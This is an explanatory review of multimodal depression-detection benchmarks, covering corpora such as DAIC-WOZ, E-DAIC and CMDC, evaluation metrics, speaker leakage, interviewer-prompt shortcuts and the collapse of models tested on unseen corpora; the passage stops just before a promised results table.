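# Why benchmark gains in multimodal depression detection may stall before clinical deployment

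## What does multimodal depression detection do, and what do its benchmarks measure?

Multimodal depression detection uses machine learning to combine several kinds of recorded behaviour, such as the sound of a person's voice, their words, their facial movements, or data from their phone's sensors, and predict whether the person is depressed. Researchers call each kind of input a modality. Most systems classify the person as depressed or not, while others estimate the severity of symptoms on the scale of a standard questionnaire.

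The World Health Organization estimates that about 332 million people have depression. Clinicians diagnose it largely by asking questions, so the result depends on what patients are willing and able to report. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025), a review of 105 studies, explains why many researchers have turned to the voice. Recording is cheap and can be done remotely. Depression also disturbs the motor and cognitive processes that produce speech, so it may leave traces that a speaker cannot easily control. Researchers hope to find similar signs in people's faces and wording.

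Researchers measure progress in multimodal depression detection with benchmarks. Each benchmark has a corpus, which is a fixed collection of recordings with a depression label for each participant, and an agreed task and metric for comparing models. Some published scores are nearly perfect, yet Maran and colleagues conclude that speech analysis has only limited readiness as a standalone clinical tool.

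### From an interview to a verdict

*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) describes how a depression detection system processes an interview from E-DAIC, a corpus of English conversations between participants and an animated interviewer called Ellie. E-DAIC's transcripts include only the participant's side, so Ishikawa and Duke recovered the full dialogue from the audio. Speech-recognition software transcribed the audio, and a second program identified which of the two voices was speaking. This produced an ordered list of utterances, each with its speaker, start time and end time.

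Two pretrained language models then each convert every participant turn into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Joined end to end, the two lists have 1,792 entries. Four more numbers give the turn's length in seconds, characters and words, and the length of the pause before it. Separately, a large language model receives the full dialogue and is instructed to act as an expert in psychiatric diagnosis. It estimates the participant's PHQ-8 score and returns a single probability of depression. The PHQ-8 is a self-report questionnaire with eight items worth 0 to 3 points each, and a total of 10 or more out of 24 is the usual cutoff for depression.

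Models need separate features for voice and face. Acoustic features describe how speech sounds, regardless of the words. Of the 105 studies that Maran and colleagues reviewed, 91 used spectral features, which describe how sound energy spreads across frequencies, and 58 used prosodic features such as pitch, loudness and rhythm. Only 15 used the words themselves. For video, software typically tracks gaze and facial expression frame by frame.

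Combining the modalities is called fusion, and developers do it at one of three points. In early fusion, they join the features of all modalities into one long list before training a classifier. The classifier can then learn from combinations, such as a long pause before a bleak answer, but the list soon has far more entries than the corpus has people. In late fusion, each modality has its own complete model, and a rule combines the models' scores. Ishikawa and Duke reproduced a late-fusion system that Daly and Olukoya had built for Italian speech. One network scores the sound, a language model scores the transcript, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines the result. Late fusion works well even when the camera is missing or the transcript fails, but it cannot learn a pattern that exists only in the combination of sound and words.

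The E-DAIC system uses intermediate fusion. Each modality passes through a few network layers of its own, and a shared network, trained as a whole, combines the compressed results. For each turn, the system compresses text, turn structure and the language model's probability to 192 numbers, audio to 64 and video to 48. A recurrent network then processes the turns one by one and learns how much weight to give each. In Ishikawa and Duke's checks, versions with audio and video did not consistently beat the version that used only text and the language model's probability.

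The system must combine all of this into one score per person. Many systems first split the interview into pieces. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* aligns its inputs in 30-second segments, while a Chinese text system that Ishikawa and Duke reproduced scores each answer separately and averages the probabilities. A cutoff then determines whether the person's score counts as depressed. The cutoff is commonly 0.5 by default, but developers can choose another. When Ishikawa and Duke chose the cutoff for the language model's probability on their training participants, the best value was about 0.15, so a participant with a 20% probability counted as depressed. Such scores can rank people usefully even if they don't match the actual chance that a person is depressed.

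### The corpora

Research on depression detection relies heavily on the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC) and its derivatives. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, reviewed studies that detect depression from spoken or written language. In the 2026 journal version of that review, 73 of 131 performance estimates came from these recordings (73 of 129 in the earlier preprint). Speech research relies on them less. Maran and colleagues found DAIC-WOZ, the version of DAIC that most groups use, in 35 of 105 studies, and more than half of their studies had collected their own recordings. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression*, also found DAIC-WOZ to be the most common corpus.

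"WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz, because a hidden human operator controls Ellie while the participant talks to her. E-DAIC adds sessions in which software runs Ellie without an operator. *Harnessing multimodal approaches for depression detection using large language models* reports that the official test set consists entirely of these automated sessions, so even within this one corpus, a model trains partly on operator-controlled interviews but is tested only on automated ones.

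The corpora from China and Italy are based on patients. *Chinese Multimodal Depression Corpus* (CMDC; Zou, 2022) contains semi-structured interviews meant to support screening. *The Androids Corpus* (Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli) contains recordings of Italian speakers reading a set text and answering an interviewer's questions. For *A multi-modal open dataset for mental-disorder analysis* (MODMA), Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2022) recruited patients at a hospital in Lanzhou and controls by poster. The speakers answered 18 questions, read a story and word lists aloud, and described pictures. PDCH, also Chinese, consists of clinical consultations.

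| Corpus | People | Country and language | What each person did | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 189, about 30% depressed | United States, English | One interview with Ellie | PHQ-8 |
| E-DAIC | 275 (86 depressed, 189 not) | United States, English | One interview with Ellie | PHQ-8 |
| CMDC | 78 (26 depressed, 52 not) | China, Chinese | One interview of 12 questions | MINI diagnosis; PHQ-9 for severity |
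| ANDROIDS | 118 (64 depressed, 54 not) | Italy, Italian | Up to two recordings: reading and interview | Psychiatrist's diagnosis |
| MODMA (speech part) | 52 (23 depressed, 29 not) | China, Chinese | One session of about 25 minutes, three tasks | Psychiatrist's diagnosis and MINI |
| PDCH | 100 patients | China, Chinese | Clinical consultation | HAMD-17 |

The last column mixes different kinds of instruments. Participants fill in the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9 and the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI) themselves. The PHQ-9 is the PHQ-8 plus an item on thoughts of death or self-harm, and the BDI is a 21-item severity scale used for the labels in 23 of Maran and colleagues' studies. A clinician rates 17 symptoms on the Hamilton scale (HAMD-17). The MINI is a structured clinical interview in which a trained interviewer asks fixed questions to reach a diagnosis. Whichever instrument a corpus uses becomes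 its reference standard, and models are scored on how well they agree with that standard, even where it is wrong.

D-Vlog, a collection of YouTube video blogs, departs furthest from clinical practice because annotators labeled the vlogs by judging their content. When annotators infer depression from a post, the label comes from the same material that a model then uses to predict it. Fisher and colleagues excluded social media text from their review partly for this reason.

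Later papers often misdescribe these corpora. *Multimodal Depression Detection Through Conversational Interactions with an Emotion-Aware Social Robot* reports that E-DAIC has 189 sessions from 100 participants and "expert-rated" PHQ-8 scores, although the corpus has 275 participants and the PHQ-8 is a self-report form. Neuberg, De Prisco and colleagues (2026), in *Automated speech analysis in depressive disorder*, report 185 recordings from DAIC-WOZ but then divide them among 188 people. Maran and colleagues report about four non-depressed participants for every depressed one in DAIC-WOZ, but 30% of its participants are depressed, so the ratio is a little over two to one. This last error affects how results are read, because a program that labels everyone healthy would be right 80% of the time at a ratio of four to one, but is right 70% of the time at the true ratio.

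The corpora also shrink when a study needs every modality. *Efficacy of swarm-based neural networks in automated depression detection* reports that only 45 of CMDC's 78 participants appear on video, and 19 of those 45 are patients. DAIC-WOZ's test set has 47 interviews, so classifying one more person correctly raises accuracy by about two percentage points. Because many groups compare models on so few people, the ranking of the leading models is not very stable.

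### What the metrics count

Ishikawa and Duke tested their text-based system on each of the 275 E-DAIC participants after training it on the other 274. The results fit in a small confusion table.

| | Model: depressed | Model: not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 label: depressed (86) | 54 | 32 |
| PHQ-8 label: not depressed (189) | 34 | 155 |

Sensitivity is the share of depressed people whom the model flags, here 54 of 86, or 62.8%. Specificity is the share of non-depressed people whom it does not flag, here 155 of 189, or 82.0%. Accuracy is the share of all people whom it classifies correctly, here 209 of 275, or 76.0%. Labeling everyone non-depressed would give an accuracy of 68.7%, because most people in the sample are not depressed. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this imbalance. The model's balanced accuracy is 72.4%, compared with 50% for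 labeling everyone non-depressed.

The F1 score takes a different route. It combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged people who carry the depressed label, here 54 of 88 or 61.4%. (Medical papers call precision the positive predictive value.) F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either part is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

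This formula gives an F1 of 0.621 for the depressed group and 0.824 when the non-depressed group is the target instead. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.723. Papers sometimes report only one of the class scores, or an average weighted by group size, so a 0.82 in one paper and a 0.72 in another may come from the same model.

Accuracy can be misleading when few patients have depression. One study in Fisher and colleagues' tables searched the emails of 4,070 cancer patients for signs of depression, and only 127 of the patients had the diagnosis. The model's accuracy was 92.5%, but its sensitivity was 13%, so it missed nearly nine in ten of the depressed patients. A rule that flagged nobody would have had an accuracy of about 97%.

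Unlike all these measures, AUROC does not depend on the cutoff. It is the chance that the model gives a random depressed person a higher score than a random non-depressed one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A model can rank people better than another but classify them worse at the chosen cutoff. In Ishikawa and Duke's experiment, the language model's probability alone had a higher AUROC than the combined system (0.825 against 0.768) but a lower macro-F1 (0.686 against 0.723).

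Studies that predict severity report the mean absolute error instead, which is the average distance in points between the predicted and actual questionnaire totals. For text models on the DAIC corpora, Fisher and colleagues list errors from 3.2 to 9.0 points, many of them near 4. On the PHQ-8, an error of 4 points can turn a true score of 8, below the cutoff, into a predicted 12, above it.

### Reported accuracy

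The best published scores are very high. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a review of screening studies, lists an AUROC and an F1 of 0.99 for a model by Mao and colleagues that combines speech and text on DAIC-WOZ. Six of the ten studies in the same list, including this one, had no external validation, so the finished model was not tested on people and recordings from another source. Ishikawa and Duke reproduced public systems for CMDC and ANDROIDS that have F1 scores of about 0.95 on the corpus each was built for.

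Such figures look less solid beside other results on the same recordings. In Fisher and colleagues' tables, the accuracy of text models on the DAIC corpora ranges from 40% to 100%. The 100% comes from a 2016 model that classified every whole interview correctly, but only 53% of single sentences. Differences in method explain some of the spread, since some studies sort people into two groups and others into five, and some include recordings of the same speaker in both training and test data. But nobody could tell from such a wide range how well depression can be detected from an interview.

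Meta-analyses, which pool results across many studies, show more modest performance. For speech, Maran and colleagues pooled the highest accuracy each study reported among its algorithms and got 81% (95% confidence interval 79% to 83%). Pooling the lowest gave 66%. Between the pooled lowest and highest results, sensitivity ranged from 63% to 84% and specificity from 60% to 83%. Not every study reported a lowest figure, so the two averages cover somewhat different sets of studies. Even so, the fifteen-point gap in accuracy is a reason to be cautious about abstracts, which usually report only a paper's best result.

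For text, Fisher and colleagues found a pooled accuracy of 80% across 43 studies. They took one representative result per dataset so that the many DAIC papers would not dominate the average, but where a paper tried several models, they took the best result. Pooled balanced accuracy, available for only 16 studies, was 71%. The source of the text mattered more than the sophistication of the model. Accuracy was 84% for structured clinical interviews and 70% for conversations between patients and therapists, although the 70% comes from only two studies. Asking directly about mood, sleep and energy evidently elicits the words that a model needs to detect depression.

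Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) were stricter in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, accepting only clinicians' diagnoses and PHQ-9 scores as labels. They excluded 127 studies that used only public corpora, which left 15 models from 11 studies. The pooled correlation between the models' predictions and the labels was 0.605, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

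None of these averages predicts the result of a new study well. The usual measure of disagreement among studies is I², the percentage of the variation in results that chance differences between samples cannot explain, and anything above 75% counts as high. It was 96.7% for the highest accuracies in speech, 98.4% for accuracy in text, and 85.9% for the correlations of Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also computed a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study should fall, which ran from 0.14 to 0.85. A clinic that commissioned a new text model based on the average could get one that is nearly useless or one that is excellent. Fisher and colleagues tested whether language, type of feature, type of classifier, sample size or the source of the text explained the disagreement. Only the source of the text did, and it accounted for 13.6% of the variance.

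The pooled figures also describe single modalities, because Maran and colleagues and Fisher and colleagues both included multimodal studies only if they reported separate results for speech or for text. The averages therefore exclude any gain from fusion, which has to be estimated from comparisons within individual studies, such as the one on E-DAIC in which audio and video added little.

### Screening, diagnosis and monitoring

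What an accuracy figure means depends on how a clinic uses the system. Screening looks for depression among people who have not sought help for it, most of whom will not have it. In speech studies that reported how many participants were depressed, Maran and colleagues found an average of 46%, whereas the World Health Organization's estimate for adults worldwide is 5.7%. As depression gets rarer, a larger share of the people a system flags are not depressed, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Evidence for screening therefore has to come from unselected groups, with a structured interview to establish who is depressed.

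A system that assists diagnosis is instead used on people who are already unwell, many of them with anxiety, bipolar disorder or exhaustion. It must distinguish depression from conditions that resemble it. The task in most corpora is easier. Cai and colleagues, for instance, excluded controls with any personal or family history of mental disorder. Fisher and colleagues list a small Korean study that compared 60 depressed patients with 17 who had other psychiatric illnesses. The model identified 96% of the depressed patients but correctly ruled out depression in only a quarter of the others.

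Monitoring means checking whether a patient the clinic already knows is getting better or worse. Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder*, collected speech for this purpose, recording 550 samples from telephone interviews with 267 people in routine care, about two per person. DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and MODMA have only one session per participant, so a model can learn from them how depressed speakers differ from others, but not how a person's speech changes during recovery. Fisher and colleagues caution that a model that detects depression well may not track symptoms well. Someone who has always spoken slowly and in a flat voice could get a high score at every appointment, even when their symptoms have improved.

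## How much of a high benchmark score reflects depression?

Each participant in DAIC-WOZ has one label, which applies to everything they say in the interview. If recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test data, a model can recognize the voice and repeat the label without detecting anything about depression. Researchers call this problem speaker leakage, and it usually happens by accident. Two hundred interviews are very few for training a large network, so developers cut them into thousands of short segments. If they then split the segments at random rather than by person, nearly every test speaker also appears in the training data.

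### Recognizing the voice

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much leakage adds to a score. They removed the interviewer's speech from the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews and joined every five consecutive utterances by a participant into one segment, which gave 6,545 segments. They then set aside 38 randomly chosen speakers and split each speaker's set of segments in half. One half from each speaker, 714 segments in total, served as the test set throughout.

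They trained every model twice. The first training set had 5,117 segments from the other 151 speakers, so it included none of the test speakers. The second replaced 714 of those segments with the remaining half of the test speakers' segments. The two training sets were the same size and the test set stayed the same, so the only difference was whether the training data included segments from the test speakers.

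A model built on Wav2Vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network, classified 97.65% of segments correctly when its training data included the same speakers, but only 58.74% when the speakers were new. The table gives the results for all six basic models. "Frozen" means that the developers left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a classifier on top of it, while "fine-tuned" means that they trained the network too. The last column gives the share of segments for which the model could also identify the speaker after training on all 38 speakers. Random guessing would be right 2.6% of the time.

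| Model | Accuracy, speakers heard before | Accuracy, new speakers | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0, frozen | 76.8% | 54.1% | 95.9% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 97.7% | 58.7% | 91.0% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 with all layers combined, frozen | 76.3% | 64.5% | 96.2% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 with all layers combined, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 70.3% | 95.0% |
| XLS-R plus standard acoustic features, frozen | 62.3% | 57.3% | 8.3% |
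| XLS-R plus standard acoustic features, fine-tuned | 67.0% | 58.7% | 4.6% |

The fine-tuned model's accuracy of 58.74% is probably only about four points better than a constant answer would score on the test set. Another variant in the study had an accuracy of 54.76% and an F1 of 0.7077 with both training sets, which are exactly the scores it would get if it gave all 714 segments the same answer and was right about 391 of them. In that case, a constant answer scores about 55% on this test set. A constant answer of "not depressed" would score 70% on the whole corpus, but the test set may have different proportions because its segments come from only 38 people, and talkative people contribute more segments. The best model reached 70% on new speakers, so the voices may well contain some information about depression, but much less than a score of 98% suggests.

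The models based on XLS-R could hardly tell speakers apart, and they gained only five to eight points when tested on speakers from their training data. This supports the explanation that the other models were recognizing voices. The link is imperfect, since the frozen Wav2Vec models identified speakers best but detected depression with only about 77% accuracy. These models contained information about identity, but a simple classifier could not make full use of it. Fine-tuning, which developers use to get the best results, also makes it easier for a model to memorize speakers.

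Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, found a similar effect on E-DAIC and the Chinese corpus MODMA, using logistic regression on features from a frozen speech network. When they allowed segments from the same speaker in both the training and test data, F1 for the depressed class rose from 0.481 to 0.747 on E-DAIC and from 0.628 to 0.856 on MODMA. A subtler leak, using the test data to scale the features, changed F1 by less than 0.001. Recognizing speakers' voices may not account for the whole rise, because the three-second segments overlap by half and a random split can put the same 1.5 seconds of sound in both the training and test data.

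A speaker's voice is much easier to learn than their mood. In *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) measured average pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length for each DAIC-WOZ participant, separately in two halves of the interview. The correlations between halves ran from 0.84 to 0.996, so the averages describe a speaker very consistently. Their correlations with the PHQ-8 score never exceeded 0.044, and the study could rule out any as large as 0.16. Very little speech is enough to pick up such a profile. In a separate collection of podcasts, averages of pitch and loudness over just 10 to 20 words agreed at 0.80 between different episodes with the same speaker.

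A neural network may find patterns in the voice that these four simple features miss. The study also could not rule out a small difference limited to the 56 participants labeled as depressed. Still, pitch and loudness are among the features researchers most often cite as signs of depression, and in this corpus they show who is speaking but almost nothing about how depressed that person is.

### How often it happens

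Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, checked 66 studies that estimate depression severity on DAIC-WOZ. At least 6 had speaker leakage, and another 16 described their data preparation too vaguely to tell, so the share with leakage is between 9% and 33%. Only 10 studies had published their code, and only 5 documented their methods well enough to meet the review's minimum standard for reproducibility.

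In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues found a higher figure for speech. They re-examined the 25 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues and judged that 12 had leakage or a high risk of it. The strength of their evidence varies, from a leak in one study's published code to training and validation curves that match suspiciously well in two others. Even so, averaging the results in a meta-analysis cannot correct for leakage, because leakage pushes every affected result in the same direction. The problem also extends beyond DAIC-WOZ. Pattanayak and colleagues found that the public code of an earlier study, which had an F1 near 0.95 on the Chinese corpus CMDC, split segments at random.

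Leakage can also make the finished model worse. Developers usually keep back part of their training data as a validation set (also called a development set) to decide when to stop training and which version to keep. Danylenko and Unold trained a model to estimate PHQ-8 scores from audio, dividing the training and validation data either by person or by utterance, and ran each version 25 times. Dividing by utterance, which can put the same person in both sets, cut the average validation error from 4.98 points to 3.60. But when they tested both versions on a fifth of the participants, held out from the start, the leaky version had an error of 5.37 points and the clean one 5.00. Predicting the training participants' average score for everyone gave an error of 5.15, so the clean version was barely better than that and the leaky one was worse. Leakage had a much smaller effect with text, probably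 because a transcript contains less information about who is speaking.

Sha and colleagues also looked for depression in a larger set of recordings without leakage, from 773 patients at specialty clinics in North America. About 13% of the patients scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The team tried three standard classifiers on eleven acoustic features that had looked promising in earlier, small samples, and a neural network on more detailed sound data. Balanced accuracy was between 50% and 54%, where 50% is guessing, so the features' earlier promise did not hold up in the larger sample. The patients were reading a set text aloud, and the team did not tune its models or use a large pretrained speech network, so a stronger system might do better.

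### Training a model to ignore the speaker

If models rely on identity, developers can try to remove it. The usual method is speaker-adversarial training. A second classifier tries to identify the speaker from the same internal features that the depression classifier uses. Normally, training would adjust those features to help both classifiers. Here a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the speaker classifier's corrections before they reach the features. The features therefore change in a way that reduces

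depression error − λ × speaker-identification error,

where the number λ sets how strongly the training penalizes features that reveal the speaker. Ideally, the features that remain carry information about depression but not about identity.

Yeh and colleagues added this training to all six models in their leakage experiment. Accuracy on new speakers rose by two to four points for three models and fell by four to nine points for the other three. The fine-tuned Wav2Vec model improved from 58.74% to 62.36% on new speakers, but scored 94.78% on speakers it had been trained on. It could still identify the speaker in 67% of their segments, down from 91%, so the added training had removed only part of the information about identity.

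Every speaker in these corpora has a single label, so any feature that separates depressed from non-depressed people also helps to tell speakers apart. Strongly suppressing information about speaker identity can therefore remove signs of depression too, which may be why half of the models got worse.

*Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* (Tabaraei, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2026) combined sound and transcripts from 116 interviews in the Italian ANDROIDS corpus and kept each person's recordings on one side of every split. Speaker-adversarial training raised accuracy from 90.7% to 93.2% and F1 from 90.9% to 94.2%. With 116 people, the accuracy gain is about three more correct answers. The paper reports that the gain was not statistically significant, and it includes no tests on other corpora.

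Their baseline is perhaps the more interesting result, because it shows that a model can exceed 90% on speakers absent from its training data. Speaker leakage therefore does not explain every high score. Regularities of a particular corpus can also raise a model's score, as Ishikawa and Duke found when another ANDROIDS system with a near-perfect score failed on most recordings from outside that corpus.

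### What 56 people can settle

A clean split still leaves the problem of size. The official test set of E-DAIC has 56 participants. Suppose a model classifies 45 of them correctly, an accuracy of 80%. If the 56 are a random sample of the people the model might meet, the standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 56) ≈ 0.053,

and the 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction. The true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Halving this margin would take four times as many people. Papers often present a gain of two or three points as an advance, which is well inside this margin.

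Comparing two models on the same people is somewhat more precise than this calculation suggests, because the same easy and difficult cases affect both scores. Ishikawa and Duke therefore tested the rankings directly. They built 96 configurations from eight combinations of inputs, two ways of summarizing a person's turns and six learning algorithms. They first ranked the configurations by cross-validation on the 219 participants outside the official test set. They divided these participants into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on each group once. They then ranked the same configurations on the official test set.

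The configuration that ranked first in cross-validation ranked 20th on the official test, and the official winner had ranked 41st in cross-validation. The two rankings shared no configuration in their top three and one in their top five. To see how much the official ranking depended on who was in the test set, Ishikawa and Duke drew 4,000 samples of 56 from its 56 participants, with replacement. The winner kept first place in 32.3% of the samples, and its rank ranged from 1 to 19 in the middle 95% of them.

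The official test can still separate good configurations from bad ones, but it can't reliably separate the first from the tenth. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.70, and with 96 competitors, a ranking by pure luck would put any given configuration first about 1% of the time. Chance is probably not the only cause of the disagreement between the rankings, since only the official test consists entirely of automated interviews.

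Only 20 of the 66 studies that Danylenko and Unold checked reported results on a held-out test set. The rest reported the score on the validation set, which the developers had often already used to choose their model. Choosing a model this way inflates its score, because some of its advantage is luck on those particular people. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* cites a 2021 system by Dai and colleagues that combined several modalities and had an F1 of 0.96 on the DAIC-WOZ development set but 0.67 on the test set. Luck can also affect the score of a single run. In a small experiment with a simple classifier, Sha and colleagues changed only the random seed, the number that determines how software divides the data and makes its other random choices. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 76% over 50 seeds. Only 1 of the 25 studies they re-examined had used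 more than one seed.

Ishikawa and Duke tested their E-DAIC system on every participant in turn, which avoids depending on one small test set, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.723. As far as they know, this is the highest score reported under this protocol. Calling everyone non-depressed would give a macro-F1 of about 0.41, and their model based only on embeddings of the participants' words reached 0.621. A score near 0.72 is a more believable estimate of what current methods can do on new E-DAIC participants than the published scores above 0.9. It still applies to only one corpus, and with 275 participants, the accuracy has a margin of error of about five points.

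### The interviewer's questions

A model can also pass a strict test on new people for the wrong reason. In DAIC-WOZ, the animated interviewer, Ellie, has a fixed set of 191 prompts, and a hidden operator chooses the next one based on what the participant has just said. Several research groups gave their models both sides of the conversation and reported better results, which they attributed to the added context.

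Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected another cause and trained models on Ellie's prompts alone. These models classified participants at least as well as models trained on the participants' answers. On the development set of 35 interviews, a network that links words to the interviews in which they occur had a macro-F1 of 0.88 with Ellie's prompts and 0.85 with the participants' answers, a difference of roughly one person. A language model that can process long documents had a macro-F1 of 0.84 with the prompts and 0.72 with the answers.

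The follow-up questions explain this. In the second half of the interview, Ellie turns to past mental health problems and may ask whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. A yes leads to further questions, such as how long ago the diagnosis was and whether the person still goes to therapy, so Ellie's questions alone reveal the answer. In one interview that Burdisso and colleagues analyzed word by word, the model relied on four questions and did not use anything else. It did not even use the question about the diagnosis itself, which people with no such history may also hear. When they trained the language model on only the second half of each interview, it did as well as with the whole. With only the first half, its score dropped to 0.60. Combining the two networks, one for each side of the conversation, brought macro-F1 to 0.90, then the highest score reported for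 text on this corpus, but they presented it as a measure of the bias rather than as progress.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso et al., 2026) extended the test to other corpora. The effect was largest on ANDROIDS, where interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The language model's macro-F1 was 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participant's. A companion model relied mainly on prompts about family, work and the past week. ANDROIDS comes without transcripts, so the team produced them with software. Such software sometimes assigns a sentence to the wrong speaker, so some of the participants' words may have been counted as the interviewer's.

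On the official test sets the pattern was less consistent. The language model did better with the interviewer's words than with the participant's on E-DAIC (0.56 against 0.40) but worse on DAIC-WOZ (0.53 against 0.68). The word network scored slightly higher with the interviewer's words on DAIC-WOZ (0.62 against 0.59), but both scores were far below its development-set results, which were above 0.84. The shortcut clearly exists, but nobody knows how many points it adds to a typical published result.

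Giving models the interviewer's turns could affect many benchmark scores. Danylenko and Unold found that 28 of the 66 studies they reviewed did this, and another 17 did not make clear whether they had. Among the five studies they reviewed in detail, the models with the lowest errors used the interviewer's turns.

A clinician's choice of questions is evidence about a patient, but a model that has learned to read those choices mostly repeats what the interviewer has already noticed, and it depends on a particular script. Ellie's questions also have some influence on Ishikawa and Duke's own system, because the large language model that supplies one of its inputs reads them. Ishikawa and Duke point out that this model never trained on E-DAIC's labels, so it could not learn which prompts go with depression in that corpus. It could still infer that someone is likely to be depressed when an interviewer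 asks whether therapy is helping.

### Talking about symptoms

Removing the interviewer's turns leaves a related problem in what participants say. Some parts of an interview are about sleep, mood or hopelessness, and others are about travel or family. Ishikawa and Duke tested how strongly the topic affects E-DAIC models' scores. They used a language model to rate short stretches of each participant's speech from 0 to 3 for how directly each stretch dealt with symptoms of depression. From these ratings, they put together two passages per participant, one dense with symptom talk and one with little or none, and compared the detection models' scores for the two.

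Both passages came from the same person, so a model that had identified a lasting sign of depression in the way people talk should have scored them about equally. On average, the text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher for the passage about symptoms, while the audio model's was 0.004 lower. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave similar results.

The text model must also have raised its scores for people without depression. Even if the probability had risen from 0 to 1 for all 86 participants with the depression label, and had stayed the same on average for the other 189, whose PHQ-8 scores were below the cutoff, the mean increase would have been 0.31. The rest of the increase must have come from those 189 participants. So the model responds to the subject of the conversation, and anyone who talks at length about bad sleep or low mood risks a higher score.

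The flat result for audio is harder to interpret. The audio model may pick up something about the voice that doesn't depend on the topic, or it may have learned nothing useful about depression. Its weak results on new speakers make the second explanation a real possibility. The experiment also relies on a language model to judge what counts as symptom talk, and no clinician checked those judgments. Different ratings could change the size of the effect, but they probably wouldn't change the contrast between a large shift and none.

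Ishikawa and Duke do not conclude that the text signal is invalid. Psychiatrists ask about low mood, lost appetite and suicidal thoughts because the answers help them make a diagnosis, so a model that adds up statements about these symptoms is doing part of what a clinician does. This is a good reason not to dismiss text models as a trick, and it fits the finding that accuracy is higher for structured clinical interviews than for other kinds of text.

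It also weakens the hope that these models will find signs that patients cannot or will not report. A text model that relies on discussion of symptoms needs an interviewer who brings them up and a patient who is willing to describe them. The PHQ-8 includes direct questions about the symptoms, so it needs only a willing patient.

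## What happens when a model meets a corpus it was not trained on?

Splitting a corpus by person prevents speaker leakage, but the test participants still answered the same questions, were recorded with the same equipment and were labeled in the same way as the training participants. External validation removes these shared conditions by testing the model on people and recordings from another source.

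Few studies test a model on a corpus it was not trained on. Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout (2026), in *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, reviewed 68 studies, 56 of them on depression, and found only 2 that used an independent or cross-dataset sample. Another 3 held back part of their own recordings for a final test, and 60 relied entirely on cross-validation or resampling within their own data. The review covered PubMed, PsycINFO and Scopus, so it may have missed papers that appear only in engineering databases.

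As early as 2015, Mitra, Shriberg and colleagues, in *Cross-corpus depression prediction from speech*, trained models on German speech from the AVEC 2014 research competition and tested them on conversations between clinicians and patients hospitalized for suicide risk, recorded at admission and again at release. The language, situation and recording conditions all differed, yet some models' scores correlated with the Hamilton scale and with whether a recording came from admission or release. But nobody could have identified those models in advance without labels from the hospital.

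### Two strong models away from home

Ishikawa and Duke ran the most systematic recent test, using the two public systems that score about 0.95 on their own corpora. These are the Chinese text system, which scores each answer separately and averages the results, and the Italian late-fusion system for sound and transcripts. They applied both systems unchanged, including the cutoff of 0.5, and used the new corpora only to evaluate them, so every target corpus was unseen.

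The Chinese text model also had an AUROC of about 0.98 on CMDC, the corpus it was trained on, but it did much worse on other corpora. PDCH appears three times because Ishikawa and Duke tried three Hamilton scores as the threshold for depression.

| Chinese text model tested on | People | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA (Chinese) | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| PDCH (Chinese), Hamilton score 8 or more | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
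| PDCH, 17 or more | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| PDCH, 24 or more | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| E-DAIC (English) | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| ANDROIDS (Italian) | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |

Most of these macro-F1 scores are exactly what a model would get by giving everyone the same answer. If that answer is right for k of N people, one class has an F1 of 2k/(N + k) and the other has an F1 of 0, so macro-F1 is k/(N + k). In E-DAIC, calling all 275 people depressed is right for 86 of them and gives 86/361, or 0.238. The three PDCH scores fit a model that called all 62 patients non-depressed and was right about 9, 35 and 50 of them as the threshold rose. The model's output for each patient was the same in all three rows and only the labels changed, so the rise from 0.127 to 0.446 is not an improvement. The MODMA score also fits a constant answer that was right for 13 of 36 people.

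MODMA and PDCH are both Chinese, like CMDC, so a change of language cannot explain the failures on them. However, CMDC includes people who are not depressed, whereas everyone in PDCH is a patient, so the task changes to separating the more severely ill from the less severely ill. Results also depend on which questionnaire or diagnosis supplies the label.

The Italian system had a macro-F1 of 0.955 on its own corpus. The next table gives its results for audio alone, text alone and the two combined, with AUROC in parentheses.

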